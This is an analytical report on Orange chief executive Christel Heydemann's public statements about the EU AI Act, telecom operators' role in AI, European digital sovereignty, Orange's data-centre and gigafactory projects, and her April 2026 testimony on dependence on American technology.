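# Christel Heydemann's public statements on AI, regulation and European sovereignty

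## Heydemann, Orange and the 2023 open letter on the AI Act

Christel Heydemann has been chief executive of Orange, the French telecom group, since April 2022, and is the first woman in the post. She is a graduate of the École Polytechnique, the École Nationale des Ponts et Chaussées and the Harvard Kennedy School. She began her career at Boston Consulting Group in 1997 and moved two years later to the equipment maker Alcatel, where she worked on its merger with Lucent. In 2014 she joined Schneider Electric, a French electrical-equipment group, and ran its French business from 2017 and its European operations from 2021. She had joined Orange's board in July 2017. These dates come from AI for Good's *Christel Heydemann*, a profile on the site of a UN-backed AI commission to which she belongs.

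Orange serves 340 million customers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East and had revenue of €40.4 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's *Christel Heydemann*. The French state is its main shareholder. Orange both buys and resells American technology. At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, Heydemann named Oracle, Broadcom and Microsoft among the suppliers on which the company depends (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 28*, 2026). Orange's business arm helps corporate customers move their systems to the hyperscalers, the very large cloud providers (chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google). Orange also owns half of Bleu, a French company that runs Microsoft's cloud technology in France. Its dependence on American suppliers is therefore a risk, but it also stands to gain from selling their products, and both interests bear on what its chief executive says about regulation.

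Heydemann's views reach the public through her own speeches, interviews and sworn evidence, through letters she signed with other executives, and through company texts under her name. When she speaks for herself, a questioner can sometimes press her on an answer, but she is still speaking as a chief executive with shareholders to answer to. Her signature on a letter shows that she was willing to put her name and title to the text, but not that she wrote any of it or would have ranked its arguments in the same order. The company texts are good evidence of Orange's position but weak evidence of any views she might hold apart from it. Her known position on the EU's AI Act rests almost entirely on a letter with more than 150 signatures.

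### The AI Act and foundation models

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. It works by grading uses of AI by the harm they could do, and the European Commission's guidance page, *AI Act*, sets out four levels. Uses at the highest level are banned, including social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people for credit, must meet detailed requirements. Limited-risk systems mainly face transparency duties, and the law does not regulate the rest.

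The grading suits a system with one purpose better than it suits a foundation model, a large AI model that people can adapt to many purposes. The same model might suggest recipes for one company and screen job applicants for another. The Commission's original 2021 proposal only graded risks. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then added a chapter on foundation models, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The final law calls them general-purpose AI models and regulates them according to their capabilities. They include OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral.

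Part of the dispute over that chapter was about digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or region to control the digital systems it depends on, or at least to choose its suppliers. Definitions of the term vary, but for the executives who wrote to Brussels in 2023, it largely meant Europe having powerful models of its own.

### The letter of 30 June 2023

The Parliament approved its version of the law on 14 June 2023. Sixteen days later the executives published *Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the EU institutions, which Heydemann signed as "Orange CEO". TelecomTV's *DT and Orange join protest against Europe’s planned AI rules* also named Timotheus Höttges of Deutsche Telekom, Arthur Dreyfuss of Altice France and Ralph Dommermuth of United Internet among the telecom executives who signed. Three co-founders of Mistral and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, signed too,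 but most signatories came from companies whose main business is not training large models, among them Carrefour, Danone and Renault.

The signatories argued that the Parliament's draft would heavily regulate foundation models regardless of their use. Companies that developed or deployed them would then face compliance costs and liability risks out of proportion to the danger. Innovative companies could move abroad, and investors could pull their money out of European AI. The result, they warned, would be a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States.

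The first step of the argument describes the draft fairly, since the new chapter was meant to attach duties to the model itself. The other steps are weaker. The signatories gave no estimate of the costs, so a reader cannot judge whether they were disproportionate. A shortage of European models also doesn't lead directly to a productivity gap, because a European company can raise its productivity with an American model. The argument therefore depends on the signatories' further claim that states with the most powerful language models will have a decisive competitive advantage, and that these models will shape culture as well as the economy. This claim is more about sovereignty than productivity, and sovereignty is probably the more pressing concern for a company that already runs on American software.

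The signatories called the need for proper regulation undeniable and listed three requirements "that must be enforced": a duty of care in developing models, standard labelling of AI-generated content, and safety testing before the release of new models. But they also called it bureaucratic and ineffective to anchor the regulation of generative AI in law with a "rigid compliance logic". These positions are difficult to reconcile, since it is hard to enforce safety testing without a law that requires it.

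The German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, differs here. It lists transparency instead of the duty of care, and the three items must of course be examined (*geprüft*), with no mention of enforcement. But its prediction is stronger. Regulation would "with great probability" drive companies and capital away, where the English has "could". The same list of names, including Heydemann's, follows both texts, so it would be rash to quote either wording as her considered view of how strict the law should be.

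The signatories wanted the law to state only broad principles, instead of following the Parliament's approach. A dedicated EU body of experts would apply these principles and, in dialogue with business, keep adapting them as the technology and its risks developed. The signatories also asked for a transatlantic framework to create a legally binding level playing field with the United States.

### The replies

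Dragoș Tudorache, the Romanian member who co-led the Parliament's work on the law, answered the same day. "I am convinced they have not carefully read the text," he told Reuters, adding that the signatories had been prompted by a few people with a vested interest. According to Mukherjee (2023), who reported the exchange, he also said that the letter's suggestions were already in the draft. Supporters of the draft could point to its risk-based approach and transparency duties as evidence, but his reply did not answer the letter's central complaint that the draft regulated foundation models by statute and regardless of use.

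Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Fortune that without the Act the full weight of compliance would fall on developers and deployers, which was "more likely to stifle innovation". Her reasoning seems to be that if a model's maker does not answer for what the model does, the companies that build on it must. Orange uses Google's and Microsoft's cloud services partly to apply AI to its own data, and a company in that position may gain from strict duties on the model's maker. The letter groups together those who develop such systems and those who implement them, and does not address this possibility.

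Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg whom Fortune also interviewed, had more sympathy for the signatories. Ringe thought the Act erred on the side of caution and would make it harder for Europe to catch up, but expected start-ups to bear the burden because large companies have an "armada of lawyers". If Ringe is right, the fear expressed in the letter was reasonable for Mistral, a new company in the summer of 2023, but much less reasonable for Orange.

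### The demands and the law in late 2026

The signatories lost on their main demand. The Act as adopted regulates general-purpose models by statute, and their makers' duties have applied since August 2025. The demand for flexible, expert rule-making was partly met. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details of those duties, and 13 independent specialists drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the law firm King & Spalding's client note *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025). This process is close to the one the letter described, but the code helps companies comply with binding duties and does not replace them. The code also gives companies less legal certainty than formal European standards would, because only those standards create a presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models,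 according to European Parliament Research.

The EU now has a central regulator for these models, the AI Office, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for it among this year's changes. However, the office is part of the Commission, not a separate body of experts. The Act has no counterpart to the transatlantic framework, which a European law could hardly have created alone.

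The Act includes two of the three things the signatories accepted, labelling and safety duties for general-purpose models, with the heaviest duties for the most capable models. The third, a general duty of care, is not in the Act under that name. The signatories' side made progress outside the Act on liability, one of the letter's two complaints about cost. Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* reported in 2025 that the Commission had dropped a separate law on civil liability for AI, despite protests from members of the Parliament.

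In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. European Parliament Research gives the dates as they now stand:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; transparency duty for certain content-generating systems already on sale before August 2026 |
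| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment, in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026, slipped by sixteen months, partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. National Law Review warned companies against reading the amendment as a broad pause. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had only bought time. The delay covers high-risk uses, but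 the duties on foundation models, the chief target of the 2023 letter's signatories, began on schedule.

### Did companies leave?

The signatories attached no number or date to their prediction and named no company, so nobody can simply call it right or wrong. Some evidence counts against the strong version of it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had threatened in May 2023 to withdraw ChatGPT from Europe if the law proved too onerous, but then retracted the threat, as Mukherjee reported. The threat also illustrates a gap in the argument, since the Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU. A European company that moves to California therefore escapes it only by giving up its European customers.

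Mistral, the health-AI company Owkin and the e-commerce software company Mirakl, whose founders all signed the 2023 letter, were still signing appeals as European companies two years later. This is weak evidence about the effect of the duties on models, because those duties had not yet begun to apply. It also doesn't show what investors would have done without the law. A proper test would compare where founders set up and where investors put their money, before and after the Act and against regions without one, and would separate the Act's effect from those of Europe's other handicaps. Heydemann described one such handicap in April 2026, when she told the Assemblée nationale that small companies find it easier to grow in one European country and then leave for the United States than to reach critical size in Europe. She blamed rules that differ between member states and did not mention the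 AI Act as a cause.

### The 2025 letter and Heydemann's silence

In early July 2025 a second group of companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the duties for general-purpose models, due that August, and on the high-risk rules, due a year later. Heydemann did not sign. The full list by employer, printed in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*, includes neither Orange nor Deutsche Telekom. It does include many companies with signatories in 2023, among them Airbus, Carrefour, Dassault Systèmes, Publicis and Siemens Energy. RCR Wireless remarked that no telecom operators had signed, although the list includes United Internet, the parent of the German operator 1&1.

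The Commission refused. "There is no stopping the clock," its spokesman said, according to a Reuters report quoted in ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*. A few days later, the digital-rights network EDRi's *Open letter* (2025) announced that 52 experts, academics and organisations had written to the Commission to oppose any delay or reopening of the Act. But the companies got part of what they wanted a year later, when the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

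Orange did not sign the 2025 letter and gave no reason. Companies stay off open letters for many reasons, so its absence does not show that it endorsed the Act. But the letter is not evidence of Heydemann's views either, and she may no longer have held in 2025 the position she had signed in 2023.

Heydemann is not known to have given her own opinion of the AI Act in any speech or interview. She came closest at the April 2026 hearing, where she spoke at length about European regulation but never named the Act. She said that differing national rules could keep European industrial champions from adopting AI. This is not obviously a complaint about the Act, which is a single regulation for all 27 member states, although she also objected that national authorities apply the EU's data-protection regulation, another single text, in very different ways. The deputies had asked about dependence on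 foreign technology, which partly explains why she didn't mention the Act. But her criticisms went well beyond their question, extending to pay transparency and emissions quotas for cable-laying ships, so it seems unlikely that the AI Act was still among Orange's main grievances.

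## Conference speeches on the role of telecom operators in AI

Heydemann has said far more in public about what telecom operators should do with AI than about how the EU should regulate it. In 2024 she mostly described AI as a tool for running networks and serving customers. In March 2026 she said at the mobile industry's main trade fair that operators must become "architects of a trusted environment". Three months later, in Paris, she asked who controls the AI models themselves.

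Orange announced that Heydemann would give a keynote titled "Efficient, Ethical, Embedded" on 14 June 2023 at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair, covering both the opportunities and the risks of generative AI. She gave the keynote about two weeks before she signed the letter on the AI Act.

### AI as a tool

On 5 June 2024 Heydemann gave the opening interview at the Adopt AI Summit. According to the organiser, the consultancy Artefact, she described how AI reduced the number of network alarms and made customer service more efficient. She also spoke about adapting networks to AI. She expected this to take years, as it had for video streaming, and named computing power and electricity as bottlenecks. She said AI should make networks smarter and employees more efficient but, "most importantly", improve customers' experience.

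In March 2025 Heydemann joined the heads of Vodafone, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica on stage at the Mobile World Congress (MWC) in Barcelona. She called AI "possibly the most significant revolution we've seen in 20 years", according to Orange's *Christel Heydemann on AI* (2025). By then AI was handling 30% of simple inquiries in Orange's contact centres. She had also begun to argue that operators had a special position, because AI was moving to the "edge" of the network (phones, PCs and other equipment close to the user) and operators sat between the edge and the cloud. She asked who else was "better placed to create a secure platform" combining the two.

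Phone makers, which control the device, and hyperscalers, which control the cloud, are also candidates for the role in AI that telecom operators want. A model that runs entirely on a phone barely needs the network. An operator's position helps most when an application needs a fast response from a nearby server, as a factory control system might.

Sovereignty became a regular theme of Heydemann's speeches in 2025. At VivaTech in June, she spoke on strategic sovereignty in digital infrastructure, according to Orange Wholesale, the arm that serves other operators. In October, she closed a company event on sovereignty and digital trust that drew more than 250 people, according to Orange Business' *Summary of the "Sovereignty and Digital Trust" event*.

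### The traffic forecast and an opinion on the AI Act

Heydemann's fullest account of AI is in Capgemini's *The CEO Corner* (2025), a joint interview with the consultancy's chief executive, Aiman Ezzat. The setting was friendly, since Capgemini co-owns Bleu with Orange and reused some of her answers as a client testimonial in its *2025 Integrated Annual Report*.

Heydemann predicted that by 2030 around two-thirds of network traffic "could be related to AI in some way". Operators built today's networks mainly for downloading, but AI applications would upload much more data from sensors and cameras to the cloud, and some would need an almost immediate reply. In December 2025, at another Adopt AI event in Paris, she made a firmer forecast that more than two-thirds of Orange's traffic would be "AI driven", and asked whether it would be secure or consist of "bad bots only".

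TelecomTV's *Orange CEO poses major AI questions for telcos* (2026) compared this with a forecast by Nokia, which expects services other than AI to generate most network traffic even in 2034. Nokia sells network equipment and would gain from a high forecast, which makes its low one more credible. But the two companies may be counting different things. If a film counts as AI-related because an algorithm recommended it, a two-thirds share is easy to reach and hardly affects how much capacity an operator must build. Operators also have a reason to expect a large rise in data traffic, since it supports their demand that large platforms help pay for networks.

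In the same interview, Heydemann commented briefly on the AI Act. She called it "upcoming", although it had been in force for more than a year, and said it was designed to ensure that AI in Europe "respects our values". She counted it, with two other EU digital laws, among "important steps to protect consumers and competition". She added that Europe should regulate risks such as bias and loss of privacy, but that "we must not over-regulate to the point that we stifle innovation". Her tone was much warmer than in the 2023 letter, and she didn't repeat its complaint about foundation models or identify any rule that went too far.

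### The Barcelona speech of March 2026

On the opening day of MWC 2026, Heydemann said that AI "is no longer just a tool" and was becoming "the operating layer of our economies and societies", according to RCR Wireless' *Orange CEO*. She said that AI made it easier to innovate and sped up competition, but also required enormous amounts of computing power, energy and capital. Agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own, offered "amazing promises, but also unknown threats", she said.

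She said that technology was accelerating but trust was not, and that deepfakes and data breaches had become commonplace. Operators could respond because they ran the backbone of the digital economy, she argued, but they had gained little from this commercially. "For years we have been called a utility, a commodity," she said in a passage that Pennington (2026) also quoted in *MWC 2026*. She therefore wanted operators to protect users, keep services running, and turn trust into a competitive advantage.

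The argument is weakest where it moves from carrying data to vouching for it. Operators have experience with security and reliability, but that doesn't automatically qualify them to judge what an AI system produces.

Her figures need some care:

- She put the technology, media and telecom sector at more than $30 trillion and the share of European operators at less than 10%, with growth below 3%. As reported, the comparison leaves open whether she meant revenue or stock-market value. Ten percent would be $3 trillion, more than sixty times the annual revenue of Orange, which she describes as Europe's second-largest operator. If she meant revenue, the true share must be far smaller, which would strengthen her complaint but make the figure a poor measure of it.
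- She said that AI-generated content now exceeds human content, in volume according to TelecomLead's *MWC 2026 Highlights*. The answer depends on whether one counts articles, images or words, and a large volume of text that nobody reads does little to damage trust.
- She cited a 2025 record of one petabyte sent over a single fibre in less than a second. Engineers usually state such records in petabits, which are an eighth of the size, so a slip in the unit would matter. Either way, a speed record has no bearing on trust.

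### What the three tasks involve

Operators can detect threats with software that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it, such as thousands of devices suddenly contacting one server. Heydemann told Capgemini that Orange uses AI in this way to spot attacks and identify malware. Operators can also check where a call comes from. Fraudsters often "spoof" a number so that the victim's phone displays a bank's number. At VivaTech 2026, Orange presented Branded Call, a service that protects against spoofing and displays a verified company's name during the call.

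Continuity of service is the most traditional of the tasks and the one operators control most fully. It means building a network on the assumption that parts will fail. Operators lay separate routes so that traffic has another path when a cable breaks, and they try to detect faults before customers notice. In the Capgemini interview, Heydemann gave the example of a system that predicts congestion at one point in the network five minutes ahead and reroutes the traffic. AI can also sort through the thousands of alerts that reach a control room, many of them false.

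The competitive advantage is a bet that customers will choose an operator, or pay it more, because they believe it does the other two things well. It requires no technology beyond what those two already use.

### The limits of an operator's reach

Caller authentication can expose a false number, but it can't detect a deepfaked voice calling from a genuine one. Most video is encrypted in transit, so the operator can see which service it comes from but not what it shows. Orange's deepfake detector, which analyses voice, video and documents, is designed for contact centres and video conferences, where the customer can give it access to the material. Bain's *MWC 2026 telecoms at the inflection point* suggests that operators could warn users in real time when they suspect fake content. To do this for ordinary calls, an operator would have to analyse conversations, which conflicts with the privacy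 that Heydemann counts as part of protection.

An operator can secure its own customer records and sell security services to others. But it can't do much when a thief logs in to a retailer's database with a stolen password, because the connection looks like any other. Similarly, an AI agent that orders the wrong goods or sends a confidential file to the wrong person may produce normal traffic. The developer of the model and the company that gave the agent its permissions are much better placed to prevent such mistakes.

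### Is trust measurable?

"Today, trust is a hard performance driver," Heydemann said in Barcelona. An operator could test parts of this claim by publishing how long its outages last, how many spoofed calls it blocks, how many customer records it loses, and whether customers who rate it as trustworthy stay longer. The published accounts of the speech include no such figures, and until Orange links trust to results, the statement is mainly a sales position. Orange does advertise that the French regulator has ranked its mobile network first for quality for 15 years running, but that ranking measures the network, not trust in AI.

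There is some evidence that the problem is real. Ezzat said in the joint interview that the share of organisations that trust fully autonomous AI agents had fallen from 43% to 27% in a year. It is less clear whether customers would pay an operator to solve the problem. According to Pennington, the research arm of the industry body GSMA found that consumers would pay on average about 5% more for 5G, a figure unchanged since 2020, and that the largest group would pay nothing extra. Although this finding concerns faster networks rather than safer ones, it suggests that operators may struggle to charge for improvements.

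Some analysts and competitors were not persuaded by the industry's account of itself. The trade publication TelcoTitans headlined its report on the opening session *Trust me I'm a telco* and saw "sector insecurity" in the session. Before the congress, Strand Consult, a Danish telecom consultancy, had observed that since 3G most of the value had gone to companies building services on top of the networks. This agrees with Heydemann's diagnosis but gives little reason to expect AI to be different. Kaan Terzioğlu, the head of the operator VEON, instead urged operators to offer banking, entertainment and online medical consultations, which would give customers a reason to spend more time and money with them.

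### VivaTech 2026: from trust to control

In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign access to Anthropic's latest AI models. *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (Davies, 2026) described the decision as a reminder to Europe that rules can change overnight. Heydemann built her VivaTech keynote of 17 June around the suspension. According to the transcript on Dailymotion, she called it "a wake-up call" and said the question was no longer who had the best model but who remained in control.

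Heydemann argued that a company might be unable to rely on even an excellent model, because someone else could restrict access or change the conditions. She saw cost as another form of dependence, since AI providers charge by use and a successful project could produce a bill that "grows faster than the value created". She also worried that advanced models could find chains of security flaws faster than human teams could repair them, and said that a company was not in control if it could not investigate its own systems without "external black boxes".

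In 2025, Orange reported that Heydemann saw the dominance of foreign technology companies as an opportunity to energise the European ecosystem. Her tone had changed by 2026, when she called dependency "a strategic risk". She still opposed slowing down or withdrawing from AI, and wanted Europe to stay open to the world "but without naivety".

The keynote also undercuts part of what she had said in Barcelona. She listed data, networks, infrastructure and computing capacity among the things Europe must control, but "above all" the models and the rights attached to them. An operator can supply networks and data centres but cannot guarantee access to another company's model, so by her own ranking it does not control the most important part.

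Heydemann closed with remarks on human judgment, saying that machines would "never" supply courage, empathy or responsibility, and that a company unable to write, analyse or decide without AI was vulnerable. She offered no evidence for the claim about machines, and AI is advancing too fast for "never" to be a safe prediction, but her warning to companies is sound advice about resilience.

### Where Orange is putting its money

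Under its strategic plan, *Trust the future*, presented in February 2026, Orange aims to generate more than €600 million in value from AI by 2028. In June it named Usman Javaid, a former Amazon Web Services executive, chief AI officer from 1 September, to spread AI through its networks, customer relations and business services. His predecessor, Steve Jarrett, had explained at MWC how Orange would reach the target by the end of 2028, according to TelcoTitans' *Orangewatch MWC recap* (2026).

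The June announcement included no interim result and left unclear whether "value" means new revenue or savings, and whether the total is annual or cumulative. The €600 million target is about 1.5% of Orange's 2025 revenue. Despite the plan's name, the target is closer to the 2024 speech than to the 2026 speeches, because AI is a tool for running the company in most of the uses Orange lists.

On 27 July 2026 Orange announced exclusive talks with Morrison, an infrastructure investor, on a jointly controlled data-centre company in France. Orange would contribute five data centres on four sites. The partners aim for 400 megawatts of capacity, nearly ten times the present level. The €3 billion programme would combine Orange's existing assets, equity from Morrison, and debt. Orange would account for the venture by the equity method, recording its share of the profit without adding the venture's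 debts to its own. Heydemann said that France needed "sovereign and trusted" infrastructure (in French, *souveraines et de confiance*) and that the deal would bring out the value of Orange's existing assets.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *Orange and Morrison plan EUR 3bn French data centre venture* that the money for this European sovereignty project would come from New Zealand. Control depends less on the source of the money than on who operates the servers, whose software runs on them and which country's law binds the provider. Orange would keep operational control of the areas that house its own systems, but the announcement does not reserve the rest for European tenants or European software. A location near Paris also does not protect the data centre's customers if a foreign government suspends access to the AI model they use.

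The partners expect to sign by the end of 2026, after consulting staff representatives and obtaining regulatory approval, and to complete the deal in the first quarter of 2027. Orange has already opened the first extension at Amilly, near Chartres, where two of four new server rooms are in operation, according to Telecompaper's *Orange-Morrison venture moves ahead with French data centre expansion plan*.

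Orange belongs to AION, a French consortium bidding to build one of the EU's planned AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training and running models. The other members are Ardian, Artefact, Bull, Capgemini, EDF, iliad and Scaleway. In the joint announcement, Heydemann called for "collective action to create a powerful, open and inclusive European AI". Of the three projects, this one comes closest to her VivaTech demand, because European companies need their own computing power to train models that nobody abroad can switch off. The consortium promises "complete control" of the chain from hardware to software, though Bull's chief executive spoke only of a "mostly European supply chain".

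The European Commission opened its call for seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026 and wants them running by mid-2028 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The EU is to invest €5 billion and France €100 million (Le Monde Informatique, *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*). The Commission estimates that each site will cost at least €4–5 billion, a figure cited in Open Future's critique of the scheme, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU's money would therefore cover less than a fifth of the cost of seven sites, and the consortia would have to raise most of the rest from private investors and national governments.

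AION also has a rival in France. The ÆTHER consortium was in advanced talks in July about two sites in the Strasbourg region, according to ServerNews' *Консорциум ÆTHER готов взяться за реиндустриализацию и ИИ-возрождение Европы* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Après la Finlande, le français Bull veut bâtir la première gigafactory IA* that Bull, an AION member, agreed in October to back a Czech bid as well. As of early December 2026, AION is still a bid, with no known award.

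## The April 2026 parliamentary hearing on dependence on American technology

On 16 April 2026, Heydemann testified under oath for almost two hours before a National Assembly committee of inquiry into France's digital dependence. She had to explain how much of Orange's technology comes from abroad, two months before she told VivaTech that Europe must control its AI models. All three deputies present questioned her, namely Philippe Latombe, the chairman, Cyrielle Chatelain, the rapporteur, and Éric Bothorel. Because she was under oath, the Assemblée nationale transcript is the best public evidence of what Orange buys and from whom. The oath adds less weight to her forecasts, or to the requests on telecom, satellite and cable-ship rules that took up much of her opening statement.

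### Networks before the cloud

"Digital sovereignty does not begin with the cloud," Heydemann told the deputies. A cloud is sovereign in the legal sense if the company that runs it answers only to European law. But customers reach its servers through fibres, undersea cables and exchange points, which may belong to someone else. If those routes fail, or their owner withdraws capacity, customers can't use the servers even though they are still running. She gave the example of an earthquake off Ivory Coast a little over two years earlier, which cut three undersea cables and disconnected three of the countries where Orange operates. Orange needed 24 hours to restore a minimum of traffic over a land route from Senegal.

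She also said that American platforms now dominate the financing of new cables. Other evidence from the inquiry supports her. The Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), which Chatelain submitted on 8 July, includes an estimate by the researcher Ophélie Coelho that the digital giants owned about 28% of the world's cable capacity in 2021 and could own half within ten years. Orange competes with these companies but also works with them, as a co-owner of 2Africa, Meta's cable around Africa.

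Heydemann's point is sound for keeping a service available, but it has much less bearing on who can read the data. Owning the fibre doesn't stop an American court from ordering an American cloud company to hand over a customer's files, and a firm in Lyon that uses a data centre in Normandy doesn't need an undersea cable. Starting with networks also suits Orange, which owns its networks but buys much of its software.

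### What Orange depends on

Heydemann said that Orange's dependencies were "real" and that it managed them actively. Her answers over the two hours add up to this list:

| Layer | Suppliers she named | What Orange does about it, by her account |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile radio network | Two or three equipment makers, two of them European | Watches for a possible new supplier |
| Home internet boxes | Chips made entirely in Taiwan | No alternative mentioned |
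| Business software | Oracle, Microsoft, Broadcom (VMware), Tibco, Red Hat, Atlassian, Salesforce, ServiceNow | Exit plans for some; preference for open source |
| Public cloud | Google and Microsoft; Amazon for some applications | Its own data centres in each country where it is an operator |
| Equipment at business customers' sites | Cisco and HP; Bull to a lesser extent | Hosts some of these suppliers' products on its own international network |
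| Security products | Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Microsoft, Fortinet, SentinelOne | More European partners, such as Sekoia and HarfangLab |

Orange Cyberdefense, the group's security arm, protects more than 50,000 organisations with European staff and detection centres. But Heydemann said that it was "very dependent" on technology that is mostly American and sometimes Israeli, and that few European suppliers exist. Its customers may therefore still rely on American products to detect intrusions.

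Even a large buyer may have little bargaining power with VMware. Its software divides one physical server into several virtual ones, and a company that replaces it has to move everything running on those virtual servers. Heydemann said that Orange had held discussions with Broadcom, VMware's owner, about its commercial policy, but that these "were not negotiations". Orange plans to reduce its dependence on VMware, but she gave no date. Enedis, which runs most of France's electricity distribution network, told the inquiry that it had installed an open-source substitute on 40% of its systems and meant to stop using VMware completely by 2030.

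Heydemann gave one target for software, saying Orange wants 30% of its international network functions to be open source or developed in-house by 2028, up from 20% now. On those figures, outside suppliers would still provide the other 70%.

Bothorel then asked whether Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, could take out an Orange contract. Guillou is under American sanctions and has lost access to bank cards and many online services. Heydemann said that he could, by going to a shop with his identity card and his bank details on paper, and she agreed with Chatelain that the sanctions would not apply to Orange's offer. This shows that Orange is able to serve him, but it is harder to know in advance whether a company with so many American suppliers would take the risk. Guillou had told the inquiry that two companies in France, AXA and MSH International, stopped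 reimbursing his medical costs, although he had incurred them in Europe and had not paid in dollars.

### Data on and off the public cloud

Chatelain asked what share of Orange's data sat with the hyperscalers, and what kind of data it was. Heydemann could not give a percentage and said the share varied greatly by country. In parts of Africa, she said, Orange keeps everything in its own data centres because no public cloud is available, while some of its Eastern European businesses have moved much further towards public clouds. She described France as "halfway".

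Her clearest commitment was that Orange does not put digital twins of its networks on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds. These twins are detailed software models that would be valuable to an attacker. In France, Orange works in environments with SecNumCloud certification, which the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gives to cloud services. Orange also keeps its networks' core systems and traffic data in its own data centres. It does put some data on public clouds, and she gave the example of marketing data, such as how many customers use each offer, which she said was typically not personal data.

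That example doesn't show that Orange keeps all personal data away from American companies. Heydemann also said that Orange uses Salesforce in some countries to manage customer relations, and such software normally holds names and contact details. When Chatelain asked whether the data of someone who downloads an Orange app could end up on Microsoft's or Google's cloud, Heydemann did not say yes or no, but described how companies move applications between environments and mentioned Amazon's strength in live video.

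Heydemann also left two commercial questions open. Latombe asked how much of Orange Business' activity depended on American products, and whether those products earned it more than European ones. Heydemann gave neither figure and promised exact numbers on the division's activity later. Chatelain asked whether Orange warned customers about extraterritorial law when it sold them Google or Amazon services. Heydemann called this a fairly limited business and didn't mention any warning. Full answers would have shown whether Orange has a financial reason to keep its customers on American technology. In her report, Chatelain criticised Capgemini, Orange's partner in Bleu, for leaving the risks of extraterritorial law to the client.

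### How Bleu is separated from Microsoft

Orange and Capgemini own Bleu equally, and each appoints three of its directors. The project began when Heydemann was a board member, before she became chief executive. She said that companies such as Orange run the same applications in many European countries on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but must run some of them in a SecNumCloud environment in France. Bleu is meant to let them run those applications there without rewriting anything.

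The protection depends on separating Bleu from Azure's worldwide system. According to Heydemann, Bleu is a French company with French employees and no business outside the EU. Its own staff operate its servers in French data centres physically separate from Microsoft's, and the data cannot leave the country. Microsoft supplies the technology but has no access to the running service. She called this an "air gap", meaning that the system has no connection to outside networks. Microsoft is building a similar environment in Germany with Delos, a subsidiary of the software company SAP.

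She concluded that Bleu was "totally" sealed off from the CLOUD Act, the American law that lets US authorities demand data that US providers hold abroad. The reasoning is that an order to Microsoft would achieve nothing, because Microsoft does not hold the data, and that Bleu has no American owner the authorities could turn to. Chatelain accepted that, going by ANSSI's public statements, Bleu did seem to protect against extraterritorial law. "Totally" is still a strong word, because the United States has other ways to put pressure on French companies. In 2014, for example, BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion for breaking American embargoes with dollar transactions. That case did not involve cloud data, but it shows that French ownership alone does not protect a company from American pressure.

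Heydemann said of Bleu, "There is no technological independence," since the building blocks remain Microsoft's. She told Chatelain that Orange was only an investor and that she did not interfere, although she had just explained that Orange was also Bleu's customer and commercial partner.

To be certified under SecNumCloud, a provider must have its headquarters in the EU. No single non-European shareholder may own more than 24% of it, and non-European shareholders together may own no more than 39%. Non-European subcontractors must have no access to customers' data, and the provider must be able to run the service by itself.

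Bleu did not have this certification when Heydemann testified. She first presented Bleu and S3NS, a Thales service built on Google's technology, as France's two options for certified public cloud. Only later did she explain that ANSSI had started examining Bleu in mid-2025 and had not finished. S3NS had qualified in December 2025. The ANSSI list for June 2026 in the Assemblée nationale report includes 17 services from ten providers, among them Orange's own Cloud Avenue SecNum, but not Bleu. Bleu was aiming to qualify in 2026 and may have done so since that list.

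### If Microsoft withheld updates

Chatelain asked what would happen if the US government left the data alone but forbade Microsoft to supply updates. Without them, she said, security flaws would accumulate until the technology became obsolete. She asked how Bleu and Microsoft worked together on this risk.

Heydemann replied that Bleu would never have Azure's latest features, because adapting them takes time. If the updates stopped, she said, maintenance would gradually end and Bleu would eventually become technically obsolete. She was more worried about the many older programs at Orange that their makers no longer maintain, since cloud systems are much easier to update. She also thought that a crisis severe enough to cut off Bleu would cause problems far beyond Bleu itself.

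The comparison with old software fairly describes Orange's daily problems, but it doesn't answer the question. Being easy to update doesn't help a system if nobody supplies the update. Heydemann also never explained how updates enter the isolated system or who checks them.

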